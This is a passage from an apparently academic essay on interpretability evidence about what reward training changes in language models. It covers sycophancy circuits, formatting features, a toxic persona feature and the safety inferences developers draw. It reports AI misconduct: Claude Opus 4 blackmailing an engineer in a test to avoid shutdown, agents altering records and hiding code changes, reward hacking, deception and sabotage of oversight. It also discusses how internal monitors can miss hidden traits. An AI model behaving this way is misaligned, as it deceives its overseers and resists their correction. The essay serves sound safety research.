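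No result contradicted the token and tactic descriptions, but they did not cover most of the surprising results. Emergent misalignment refuted the claim that the model learned only the act it was trained on, and the fish recipes refuted the claim that it was now misaligned everywhere. A developer about to reward the `is_prime` answer should therefore expect the hack to appear under other prompts and should check for wider misconduct, including with questions that resemble the training task, such as a request to answer in the form of code, because ordinary questions may reveal nothing.

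## Evidence from inside the network on what training changed

A developer will think of asking for an answer in code only if something suggests that the format matters. Measurements inside the network could provide such clues before any test does. They could also help researchers choose between descriptions. For example, if rewards for special-casing had strengthened one feature that responds to graders of every kind, the strategy description would have an internal counterpart. Since 2025, several groups have compared networks at different points in training. In most cases, the changes they found don't closely match any one behavioural description.

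### One circuit behind four biases

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue, meaning text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. If a user adds "I think the answer is B", many models switch to B. This is a simple form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of the truth. Researchers usually treated it as one bias among several. A model may also switch because the prompt attributes a false earlier answer to it, mentions an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, or includes an earlier example that gives the same question a wrong label.

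Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the causes of these switches in attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the network's activity at the current one. The models they studied have hundreds of these heads. To test a head on a multiple-choice question, they copied its output at the last token of the prompt from a run without the cue into a run with it. If the model went back to the correct answer, the head's response to the cue had helped cause the switch.

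The researchers ranked heads by how many switches each reversed on its own, then replaced the outputs of the top eight together. In versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with seven to nine billion weights, these eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switches across all four kinds of cue. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. To check whether the top eight were a mixture, with a couple of heads for each bias, the researchers chose heads using three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth. In the two models where they tried this, the heads reversed 60% to 98% of the switches. The mechanism is less compact in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, where the top eight heads reversed only 44%.

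"Sycophancy" is a poor name for what these heads do, since they also respond to an irrelevant fact about option B, which doesn't express anyone's opinion. When a user named an option but claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, a small Gemma model still picked that option on 71% of questions, compared with 14% without a cue. When Gupta and colleagues cut the model's attention to an ordinary cue by a factor of ten, they removed 75% of the switches that the cue had added. The same intervention removed 76% of the accuracy that the cue had added when it pointed to the correct option, so the heads help the model follow cues whether they are right or wrong.

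The circuit also accounts for only some sycophancy. On open trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief, replacing the heads' outputs reversed 15.6% of the small Gemma model's switches, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random heads. In Llama it reversed 4 of 56 switches, one more than the best random set. Replacing the outputs had a larger effect in conversations where the model withdrew a correct answer after the user challenged it, reversing 75% of the withdrawals in Gemma and 44% in Llama.

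So the circuit covers more than any one of the four biases but less than the broad trait. Someone who thinks mechanism decides between descriptions can fairly count this as a success, because the behaviour alone didn't show whether the four biases had a common cause. A pluralist can accept the result and add a new behavioural description, "switches to the option the prompt points to in a multiple-choice question", which is as testable as the old ones.

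### What the last training stage did to the circuit

Gupta and colleagues found that the heads relevant to sycophancy existed before any training on human preferences. Sycophancy is often attributed to that training, on the grounds that human raters prefer agreement. They took a Llama model that had been through supervised training as an assistant, and gave six of the heads the weights they had in the original model, which had only learned to predict text. If the assistant training had built cue-following into those weights, the model should have switched less often. Its switching rate was 0.80 before the change and 0.81 to 0.82 after. Copying weights could alter behaviour in this setup, since putting the assistant's first twelve layers into the original model raised its rate from 0.21 to 0.90. However, the test covers only some of the heads' weights, and the heads still received input from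 layers that training had changed.

Assistant training made the model follow cues in chats. The original Llama model rarely answers correctly in chat format, so there are few correct answers for a cue to change. After supervised training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, the model chose the cued wrong option on 86% to 94% of a fixed set of questions. The full assistant model, trained on 939,000 examples, chose it on 80%. Even training on 200 examples of code raised the rate to between 81% and 91%. Nobody had demonstrated or rewarded cue-following, so a description of the examples would not have included it.

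The comparison also depends on the format. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the assistant versions of four of six models gave in to cues significantly less often than the originals. The claim that assistant training makes models sycophantic is therefore too broad, even for these multiple-choice questions.

The study comes closest to testing what rewards strengthen when it compares models from two public training programmes, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, released from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This stage rewards answers that a program can verify. The researchers measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option it pointed to. This effect was larger after the final stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points, and 11 of the increases remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The one exception was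 a model with 70 billion weights. The final stage had changed its weights 45 times less than those of the eight-billion-weight version, so this result is weak evidence about larger models in general.

The researchers swapped attention patterns between the two versions to find out what had changed inside. An attention pattern is the set of numbers that determines how much a head draws from each earlier token. They ran each version with the other's patterns in six middle layers, changing nothing else. As an invented example, suppose a cue adds 30 points to the wrong option before the final training stage and 40 points after it. If using the earlier version's patterns lowers the later version's figure to 34, the swap has moved 60% of the difference. For cues in which the user suggests an answer, the actual swaps moved 61% to 73% of the difference in both directions, in an eight-billion-weight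 Tulu model and a seven-billion-weight OLMo model.

The researchers had decided in advance that the six middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set of layers. Tulu failed this test because some random sets moved 63% to 74%. The researchers noticed only afterwards that those sets included the layer with the head that contributes most to the switches. For each model, they then drew 20 new random sets that excluded the layers of the known circuit, and every set moved less than 30%. The middle layers probably matter, but the evidence would be stronger if Tulu had passed the first test.

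These results support a mechanistic description of a reward's side effect, in which the final training stage changed where the middle layers attend and so made an existing circuit respond more strongly to cues. That description leaves out differences that are captured by naming the individual biases. On one set of questions, the effect of a wrongly labelled example grew by 13.2 points in the Tulu model, while the effect of a user's suggestion grew by 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero. In the OLMo model, the effect of irrelevant facts grew the most. Knowing only that training had strengthened a shared circuit would not have been enough to predict which bias would grow most in each model.

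### Formatting first, reasoning later

Attention heads are parts of the network that its designers built in. Features are harder to follow through training, because researchers have to find them first, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Each autoencoder has its own list, or dictionary, of features. If researchers train a new dictionary at every stage, feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this problem by training a single dictionary on activity pooled from the original model and from versions saved during reinforcement learning. They could then measure the change in any feature $f$ as

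$$\Delta_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0)$$

where $\bar a_f(0)$ is the feature's average strength before training and $\bar a_f(T)$ its average strength at the end.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model they trained with GRPO on mathematics problems for 600 steps. Only about ten of 12,288 features in a layer near the output changed substantially. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that weakened respond to connecting text and to the people, objects and units in a problem.

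The training reward required a correct answer inside a set wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Du and colleagues therefore measured how often each model gave a correct answer in the wrapper (the strict score), how often it gave a correct answer in any format (the lenient score), and how often it used the wrapper, whether or not its answer was correct.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Uses the wrapper |
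|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| After short training | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |
| Before training, with the strengthened features added | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

The strict score more than tripled, but the other columns show that this was largely because the model used the wrapper more often. A developer who saw only the strict score might have announced that the model had learned to reason better. The strict score is roughly the lenient score multiplied by the rate of using the wrapper. If the lenient score had stayed at 0.275 and only wrapper use had risen, the product would have gone from 0.025 to 0.147. The small rise in the lenient score brings it to 0.164. On this calculation, wrapper use accounts for about 87% of the increase, or 98% if the rise in the lenient score is counted first. The margins of error on the two lenient scores overlap so much that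 short training may not have improved reasoning at all.

The last row of the table comes from steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the network's activity while it generates text. The researchers steered the original model with the features that training had strengthened. At a moderate strength, this matched the effect of training. At twice that strength, the strict score fell to zero. The paper's summary says steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training, but the strict scores in the table give 114%. The margins of error imply a test of about 120 problems, so the steered model's 0.192 and the trained model's 0.175 differ by only two correct answers, which is too few to estimate the share precisely.

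Steering provides evidence that the formatting features can cause most of the early gain. But training was likely to strengthen formatting because the grader demanded a format, and a reward that ignored format might have strengthened something else. The lenient score, a better behavioural test that uses only the model's output, was enough to refute "it learned to reason better" without looking inside the network. The features helped to explain why that description was wrong.

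After another 2,000 steps of training with a constant step size, the lenient score reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model in that test. The strict score was also 0.408, because the model now used the wrapper 98.3% of the time. About 86% of the total strengthening of features had happened in the first 50 steps of training, and most of it concerned format. "Training reinforced formatting" therefore describes the early steps well, but "training reinforced reasoning" is also partly true of the whole run.

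A model can reason better after training without gaining a new ability. The researchers found 29 problems that a related model, trained for mathematics, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the earlier version solved all 29 at least once, and its attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. This fits the formula for careful and hasty answers, in which training makes correct answers more common if the model already produces some.

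The researchers also identified a small set of features that seem to take part in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model reduced its lenient score on school mathematics problems from 0.358 to 0.242, whereas removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a percentage point. But adding the arithmetic features to the original model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from training. The features therefore pass the test that removing a representation should do harm, but mostly fail the test that adding it should produce the matching behaviour. Du and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on activity the model has to sustain as it writes, which adding a constant signal can't reproduce.

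In another of their runs, the model learned a reward hack that it used only on the training problems. Its answers there shrank from 205 tokens to 9, because it wrote nothing except an answer in its tags, and its reward stayed high. On two other sets of mathematics problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length. The description "it gives graders bare answers" would have fit the training record very well but wrongly predicted what the model did on those other problems.

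### Plans and forks in the written reasoning

Wang and colleagues also found that formatting came early in their study of planning and execution tokens. To separate the two kinds from text alone, they collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Tokens in these phrases count as planning, and all others, including calculations and formatting, count as execution.

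In training runs with eight text and vision models, the models often became more certain of their execution tokens first. The variety of their planning phrases then increased, along with accuracy and solution length. Some of the stronger models showed little or no sign of the first phase. The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the errors in failed answers, and planning errors declined more than other errors. This is evidence for a description at the level of strategy, since the models changed how they approached problems across many tasks, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Giving planning tokens extra credit is a more direct test. It improved most results, though Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on two of six benchmarks.

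A different group, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, classified tokens by how uncertain the model was when it wrote them. The measure is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of each possible next token. If one token is certain, $H$ is 0. If the model is split 60 to 40 between two tokens, $H$ is 0.673. In solutions by Qwen3-8B to competition problems, more than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. Typical high-entropy tokens were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", at which the reasoning can turn in several directions. Low-entropy tokens mostly completed words, code or formulas.

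The researchers then trained models using the gradient from only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Qwen3 model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| 14 billion weights | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| 32 billion weights | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training on the other four fifths of the tokens gave much worse results in the smallest model. So a minority of tokens can produce all of the useful learning in these runs, and training on the rest may even hinder it.

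Together, the two studies do not show that rewards mainly strengthen planning. Wang and colleagues compared their planning tokens with high-entropy tokens and found that most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others probably marked a choice of wording or a step in a calculation. Most of the fifth of tokens that was enough for training were therefore not planning tokens, at least by this definition. Researchers could find out how much planning contributes by training on high-entropy tokens with the planning tokens left out.

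A token's probability can change even when the token is left out of the gradient, since an update from the word "suppose" can change how the model writes the formula after it. The experiment shows which tokens are enough to learn from, but the token description is about which outputs became more probable.

In a test on Qwen3-14B, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy before training were still among the highest afterwards. Reinforcement learning had largely kept the points where the model was most uncertain and changed what it did there. The findings on the heads behind cue-following and on the 29 mathematics problems also suggest that training built on what the models already had. The entropy findings did not require looking inside the network, because entropy is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs.

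### A feature for a toxic character

The best internal evidence for a disposition comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers leads to misconduct in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They then searched for features that had become more active and could cause the misconduct.

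The researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activity while it read ordinary text. They gave the model 44 test questions before and after the narrow training and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the original model with each of these in turn and kept the ten that produced misconduct most strongly. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and steering the misaligned copies away from it suppressed their misconduct.

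The feature became more active in every misaligned copy examined, whether the training had been about cars or code. The description "it became more like a malicious character" would lead us to expect this shared change, while "it gives bad advice about cars" gives no reason to expect it in a model trained on insecure code. This roughly meets Fodor's requirement for beliefs, that an internal structure match the description of behaviour.

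The match is imperfect, because several features with different effects were involved. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, though steering with a satire feature could produce such errors. The misaligned copies also misbehaved in different ways depending on their training data, and none of their patterns of misconduct matched the effect of any single feature. Copies trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd answers than copies trained on subtly bad advice, and also showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. "Willingness to do harm became stronger" is therefore a useful summary of several different changes.

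The misconduct and the original habit of writing insecure code could also change by different amounts. The researchers took a copy trained on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its misconduct in conversation. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the resulting copy still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A pluralist therefore has a good reason to describe both the model's character and its coding habits, since a description of its character alone would leave out this difference and a description of its coding habits alone would leave out the misconduct.

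Wang and colleagues found the clearest case in which an internal measurement detected a problem before a behavioural test did. They trained models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. With only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the model showed no misconduct on the 44 questions. Misconduct appeared in that test when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks. That model showed no misconduct on the 44 questions, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight in other tests.

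The feature was more active in the models trained with 5% bad examples, even though they never misbehaved in the test. Models trained on a larger share did misbehave, so the higher activity was an early sign of what more such training would do. In the cheating model, further behavioural tests also found the deception, so that case compares the feature with one short list of questions, not with behavioural testing in general. The feature separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, but the researchers had chosen it partly by using those same misaligned models. A fairer test would choose the feature in advance and apply it to models trained by other people on other data.

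The evidence about features in GPT-4o comes from supervised training. Wang and colleagues also rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving incorrect answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward is a single number and gives the model no example answers from a malicious character to copy, they infer that the network probably already represented something like such a character, which training could easily reach. That is plausible, but a character in the written reasoning doesn't establish that the reward strengthened the feature found in GPT-4o. Rewards also had a stronger effect on a version of o3-mini without safety training, whereas supervised training affected GPT-4o about equally with or without it. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour may matter more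 when it learns from its own answers.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with a chosen trait, such as sycophancy, and prompt a model to display it and then to avoid it. The difference in average internal activity between the two cases gives a direction in the network, which they call a persona vector. When they fine-tuned models, movement along this vector correlated with changes in how strongly the models showed the trait. This makes disposition descriptions measurable inside the network, but only for traits that somebody has already thought of. A vector for sycophancy would not have shown that a suggested answer and a wrongly labelled example work through the same attention heads.

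### What the chosen features leave out

A claim that training mainly strengthened certain features covers only the features in the dictionary. Du and colleagues' dictionary left about 52% of the variation in the layer's activity unexplained. Formatting dominated the part it captured, and training may have changed the rest in ways nobody measured. When the researchers built other kinds of sparse dictionary from the same activity, the strengthened features only partly matched. On a scale where identical directions score 1, the best matches averaged about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The general finding that training increased formatting and reduced problem content held across all the dictionaries, so it is safer than any claim about a particular feature.

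*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists instability as a known problem of sparse autoencoders, because their features can change when researchers retrain the same kind of autoencoder from a different random start. The survey also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of the field.

The methods favour results that people can interpret. Researchers rank features by how much they changed, inspect the text that activates the top few, and give each a name such as "paragraph boundary" or "toxic persona". A change spread thinly over thousands of features would rank low, and a feature with no obvious name is easy to set aside. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what misconduct to look for, it was common and simple to detect, and the training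 was brief. After a long and varied training run, the largest internal change may be unrelated to the behaviour that matters.

Most of these results also come from small models. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in models with three and seven billion weights, but removing features gave clear results only in their model with 1.5 billion. Gupta and colleagues traced the circuit in models with up to 14 billion.

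The evidence gives little support to the claim that only mechanistic descriptions are true. Researchers in all three internal studies needed a behavioural measure to identify the mechanism, such as the rate of switching answers, the use of a wrapper or the misconduct score. The more moderate claim, that mechanism decides between conflicting descriptions, has more support when the conflict is about causes than when it is about what the model can do. Replacing the heads' outputs showed that four biases shared a cause, which a table of switching rates could not have shown. But researchers used a lenient grader to settle whether the small Qwen model had learned to reason. The toxic persona feature and the exchange of attention patterns are good evidence for the mild claim that mechanism is a useful addition.

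Pluralists can point out that the internal changes matched descriptions of different breadth in different cases: formatting habits in one model, a response to cues in others, and something close to a character in GPT-4o. But they also have to accept that "the model learned to reason better" was mostly false during short training, rather than true at another level, and that dividing cue-following into four separate biases poorly reflected its causes.

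Whether internal measurements predict better than behavioural tests remains open, because none of these studies compared the two fairly. A fair comparison would give two teams the same partly trained model and the same budget. One team would measure features and circuits, and the other would run as many varied behavioural tests as the budget allowed. Both teams would then forecast what the model would do on tasks neither had chosen, before anyone saw it attempt them.

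## Which safety conclusions each view allows

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has settled which kind of evidence best predicts its behaviour. Some of the conclusions they draw from reward records, test results and internal measurements go further than the evidence. Five such conclusions show where pluralists and mechanists would object. "Mechanist" here means someone who holds the moderate view that, when descriptions conflict, the mechanism decides between them.

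### From the reward record to the model

The first inference is "Training never rewarded this behaviour, so training did not produce it." It assumes that describing the rewarded answers as tokens or tactics gives a full list of what training changed. Neither pluralists nor mechanists should accept it. Pluralists can cite emergent misalignment, where training on one act changes conduct in unrelated conversations, and mechanists can point to the shared weights that make this possible.

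Anthropic faced the question after Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent its own shutdown. The technical blog ice-ice-bear (2026) describes two explanations the company considered. Bad rewards might have accidentally reinforced such behaviour, or the model might have picked it up from the text it first learned from, and later training failed to suppress it. Anthropic came to favour the second explanation. Showing that training never directly rewarded blackmail would not be enough to establish it, because training could have made blackmail more likely as a side effect of rewarding something else.

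A missing reward is better evidence when the behaviour has an obvious source elsewhere. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, mentioning a secret goal that it must not reveal. The model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training encouraged this goal, and think the model took it from such stories. That explains why the goal was paperclips, but leaves open whether later training made the model more or less ready to supply a secret goal when prompted.

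To support the first inference, a pluralist would measure the behaviour in versions of the model saved before and after each training stage, and in a copy trained without the suspect tasks. A mechanist would also want to know whether the updates strengthened the components that produce the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluation organisation METR wants outside investigators to examine serious incidents. They would ask whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause.

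The second inference is "Every rewarded outcome was good, so training reinforced good conduct." It draws a conclusion about a disposition from a description of outcomes. The experiment in which training on honest code led to more hacking is one counterexample, and Marks and colleagues suggest another. Suppose a company wants a model to keep its operating instructions secret. When a user asks for them, the model can claim not to know them or say that it can't share them. Both answers keep the secret, so a grader that checks only for leaks will reward both. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the first answer would make the Assistant more willing to lie. Although this prediction is not an experimental result, the example shows how rewarding a good outcome can also reward a bad way of reaching it.

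A pluralist may conclude that the model came to keep secrets more often, but needs separate evidence to call it honest, such as how it answers when lying would be the easiest way to keep a secret. A mechanist would want to know which computations the rewarded answers strengthened, including those behind any written reasoning. A given model may still be honest. Anthropic reports that training on documents about the principles it wrote for Claude, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved alignment in ways that carried over to unfamiliar situations. The company learned this by testing in those situations, and could not have established it from the quality of the training examples alone.

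### Clean tests and weak signals

The third inference is that a disposition is gone because the behaviour has stopped appearing in tests. It extends results from the tested conditions to all conditions. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of test runs, whereas no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Anthropic also found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to the test lowered the measured rate of misconduct but did not improve results on separate automated audits. It calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it.

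The newer models' perfect scores are still informative, since Anthropic also used other methods and reports continued improvement on its broader alignment assessment. But a later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy. A test for blackmail would have missed all of these. We can't tell from a score of zero on the blackmail test whether these behaviours come from the same disposition as the blackmail.

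Misaligned behaviour that survives retraining can be hard to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked to reply as a Python string, about ten times the rate without that instruction. At 0.41%, a tester who used the right instruction and sampled 100 answers would still see no misaligned ones about two times in three, since $0.9959^{100}\approx0.66$. The tester would need about 730 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

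Other hidden effects in their experiments were much larger. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% were misaligned when the questions resembled a teacher's request. In another experiment, models trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography said they were Hitler 31% of the time when they saw the format used in training. Inoculation prompting cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. All of these models went through supervised training, so the figures don't measure how often rewards would leave such traces.

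Both views allow the conclusion that the behaviour fell below some rate in the conditions tested. To conclude that the disposition is gone, a pluralist would need tests on varied prompts, including some that resemble the training data. A mechanist would also check whether the components that used to produce the behaviour still respond to those prompts. Ordinary prompts alone are not enough for either check, because a circuit can be inactive on them and still be intact.

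The fourth inference, that a trait is absent because its internal marker is weak, is an explicit case of that mistake. It relies on a mechanistic description and assumes that the same internal activity accompanies the trait everywhere. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. Its persona vector for the Assistant, built by contrasting the Assistant with five very different roles, gave average readings of 47.0 in languages with plenty of training text, 37.0 in a middle group and 20.3 in languages with little. A monitor that took any reading below 30 to mean the model had dropped the Assistant character might work well in English but raise frequent false alarms in languages with little training text. If a marker for a harmful trait weakened in the same way, a monitor that relied on it would miss the trait.

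The direction of the vector also changed with language. On a scale where identical directions score 1, its similarity to the English vector was 0.918 in the first group and 0.713 in the last. At a similarity of 0.713, a probe along the English direction would register only 71% of a signal whose strength hadn't changed. A low reading may therefore mean that the trait is weaker or that the network represents it differently.

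Some internal signals have little effect on behaviour. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, a study of how models respond to their own text, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) could read a model's uncertainty about the next token from its internal activity, but changing that activity hardly affected the uncertainty. A developer could therefore infer little about what the model will do from the absence of such a signal. They also found that models can report when someone else has written the beginning of their answer, but the mechanism for this becomes active only just before the model has to make the judgement. A researcher who looked for it during ordinary writing could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

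A system could deceive users without any internal sign of lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial is sincere, so a lie detector would find nothing, though the system as a whole conceals what it could have told the user.

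A pluralist can treat a weak marker as evidence that the trait is less likely to be present, and should then run tests in the same conditions. A mechanist would have to show that the marker helps cause the behaviour, that it works across the relevant languages and formats, and that no other mechanism can produce the same behaviour. The last requirement is the hardest to meet. For example, the attention heads behind four multiple-choice biases accounted for little of the sycophancy on open questions.

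### Who is in charge of the system?

The fifth inference, that knowing the Assistant's character is enough to predict the system, has the widest consequences. It relies on a disposition description and adds that nothing else matters. Marks and colleagues ask whether the system would ever surprise us if we fully understood the Assistant's traits, beliefs, goals and intentions. If it wouldn't, developers could make it safe by ensuring that the Assistant had good intentions. Marks and colleagues are unsure, and describe a range of accounts that differ in how much goal-directed behaviour they attribute to the network itself, apart from the characters it simulates.

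The *shoggoth* account, named after a monster from horror fiction, is at one end of the range of views. On this account, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant in ways that serve them. The network needn't have a human psychology, and people might not recognise its aims. In an unusual enough situation, the network could stop playing the Assistant altogether.

At the other end, the *operating system* account treats the network as a neutral simulator that pursues goals only in the sense that its simulated characters do. On this view, the network doesn't use the Assistant for its own ends, just as the laws of physics don't use people. In the strict form, a fully trained model still only predicts text. A looser form allows small additions, such as a content filter, as long as they don't amount to new aims.

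The *router* account lies in between. Training may produce a simple mechanism that selects which persona answers, and this mechanism can pursue a goal that none of the personas has. In an invented example, a developer rewards a model for keeping users in conversation. Half of the users prefer flattery and half prefer bluntness. A flattering persona keeps 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, and a blunt persona does the reverse, so either persona alone would keep 60% of all users. A mechanism that switched persona at the first sign of boredom could keep nearly 90%, even though neither persona cares whether anyone stays. Someone who knew both personas perfectly could predict what each would say but not which would answer. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be crude compared with the personas, to have a goal that people could guess from the training, and perhaps to work badly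 in situations unlike those in training.

| Account | Aims outside the personas | Is the Assistant's character enough? | Evidence against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | Yes, and possibly alien | No | The system stays in character even in situations far from its training |
| Router | A limited goal in choosing personas | No, the selection rule matters too | The choice of persona follows from the context alone, whatever training rewarded |
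| Operating system | None | Yes, apart from errors in the simulation | The system steadily pursues a goal that none of its personas has |

Marks and colleagues also discuss a network that simulates a second human-like character, who plays the Assistant, and one that simulates a story in which a helpful Assistant later becomes corrupt. The Assistant in the story need not be planning anything bad, so even perfect knowledge of its present intentions wouldn't reveal the later change.

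Two arguments suggest that personas explain most of what current systems do. First, later training may mainly bring out abilities the network already has. The evidence for this is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which supports the claim, but in another, small models trained on chess puzzles seemed to acquire an ability from scratch. Second, a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can use that ability to do well in training, and learning tends to reuse what exists. Both arguments make new aims less likely, but they don't rule them out.

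### The coin that favours the Assistant

One experiment tests whether the Assistant's preferences affect only the Assistant's own answers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is about to flip a coin. The user promises to request a probability exercise about dice, one of the model's most preferred tasks, if the coin lands heads, and a script for mass poisoning, one of its least preferred, if it lands tails. The message stops just before the user reports the result. A neutral predictor should treat the coin as fair, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, typically gave each outcome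 a probability of about 50%.

The result counts against the strict operating system account, because the Assistant's preference affects the prediction even though the user is speaking and nothing in the message makes heads more likely. The other accounts can accommodate it. On the shoggoth account, the network has taken on preferences that match the Assistant's. Defenders of the looser operating system account can appeal to "persona leakage", meaning that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes, even though only the Assistant has aims. Alternatively, the network may have learned to predict a world in which events tend to go the Assistant's way.

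In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on open models with 400 messages. Nguyen measured bias as the probability of the outcome leading to the harmless task minus the probability of the other outcome, so 0 means both were equally likely. Base models scored close to 0. Among the trained assistants, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 0.078, or about 54% to 46%, and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights scored 0.662, or 83% to 17%. Larger models generally showed more bias, but a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.584, lower than the 14-billion-weight model.

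Nguyen also traced the bias through the training stages of an open model, OLMo 3.1. The bias appeared when the model trained on pairs of chat answers, one preferred to the other. A related model whose equivalent stage used pairs of reasoning solutions did not acquire it. Standard training of this kind adjusts the model only on the Assistant's words, so it never directly encouraged a bias about how a user's coin would land. Because training produced the bias anyway, the result is also a counterexample to the first inference.

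The bias probably doesn't come from what the models learned about users from the training data. Safety training contains many harmful requests, which should have raised the probability the model gives them, but the bias goes the other way. Further training on bad advice about finance or extreme sports reversed the bias in the small Llama model, even though the requests in those examples were harmless. When Nguyen asked the models directly which task they preferred, the more strongly a model disfavoured a harmful task, the more biased the coin for that task tended to be, with a correlation of 0.62 across six models.

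This evidence links the bias to the Assistant, but as Nguyen recognises, it doesn't show whether the cause is a leaking persona or a predictor that has acquired its own preferences. Nguyen proposes training models into several distinct characters and checking whether the bias follows the character. That would be informative, but a predictor whose own preferences had come to match each new character would give the same result.

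Some similar findings don't distinguish between the accounts. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models that had to choose an activity at random steered the choice towards their own preferences. When they had a tool that reported the time, they often looked at the time first and then decided which activity it stood for. Their choices were much less biased when the tool flipped a coin, presumably because heads naturally stands for the first option. The Assistant itself was making the choice, so every account allows for its preferences to affect the result.

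Asvin G. and Lindsey offer different evidence against a purely neutral simulator. When a trained assistant reads its own earlier answers, it is much more certain about what comes next than when it reads another model's answers to the same questions. The base model they tested shows no such difference. They interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards acting as one. But the effect arises partly because unsurprising text makes the model more certain, which also happens in the base model, so a predictor could show some of the effect without having any aims. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that the Assistant remains a point of reference even when the model plays a pirate or a dragon, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Assistant is one role among many.

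There is also evidence against a strong shoggoth account. Outside the chat format, trained models mostly write like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it treated the request as part of a code notebook and completed the file. A network with strong aims of its own might have shown them there, unless it was hiding them. On present evidence, I would rule out only the strict operating system account.

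### Why pluralism can't accept all three

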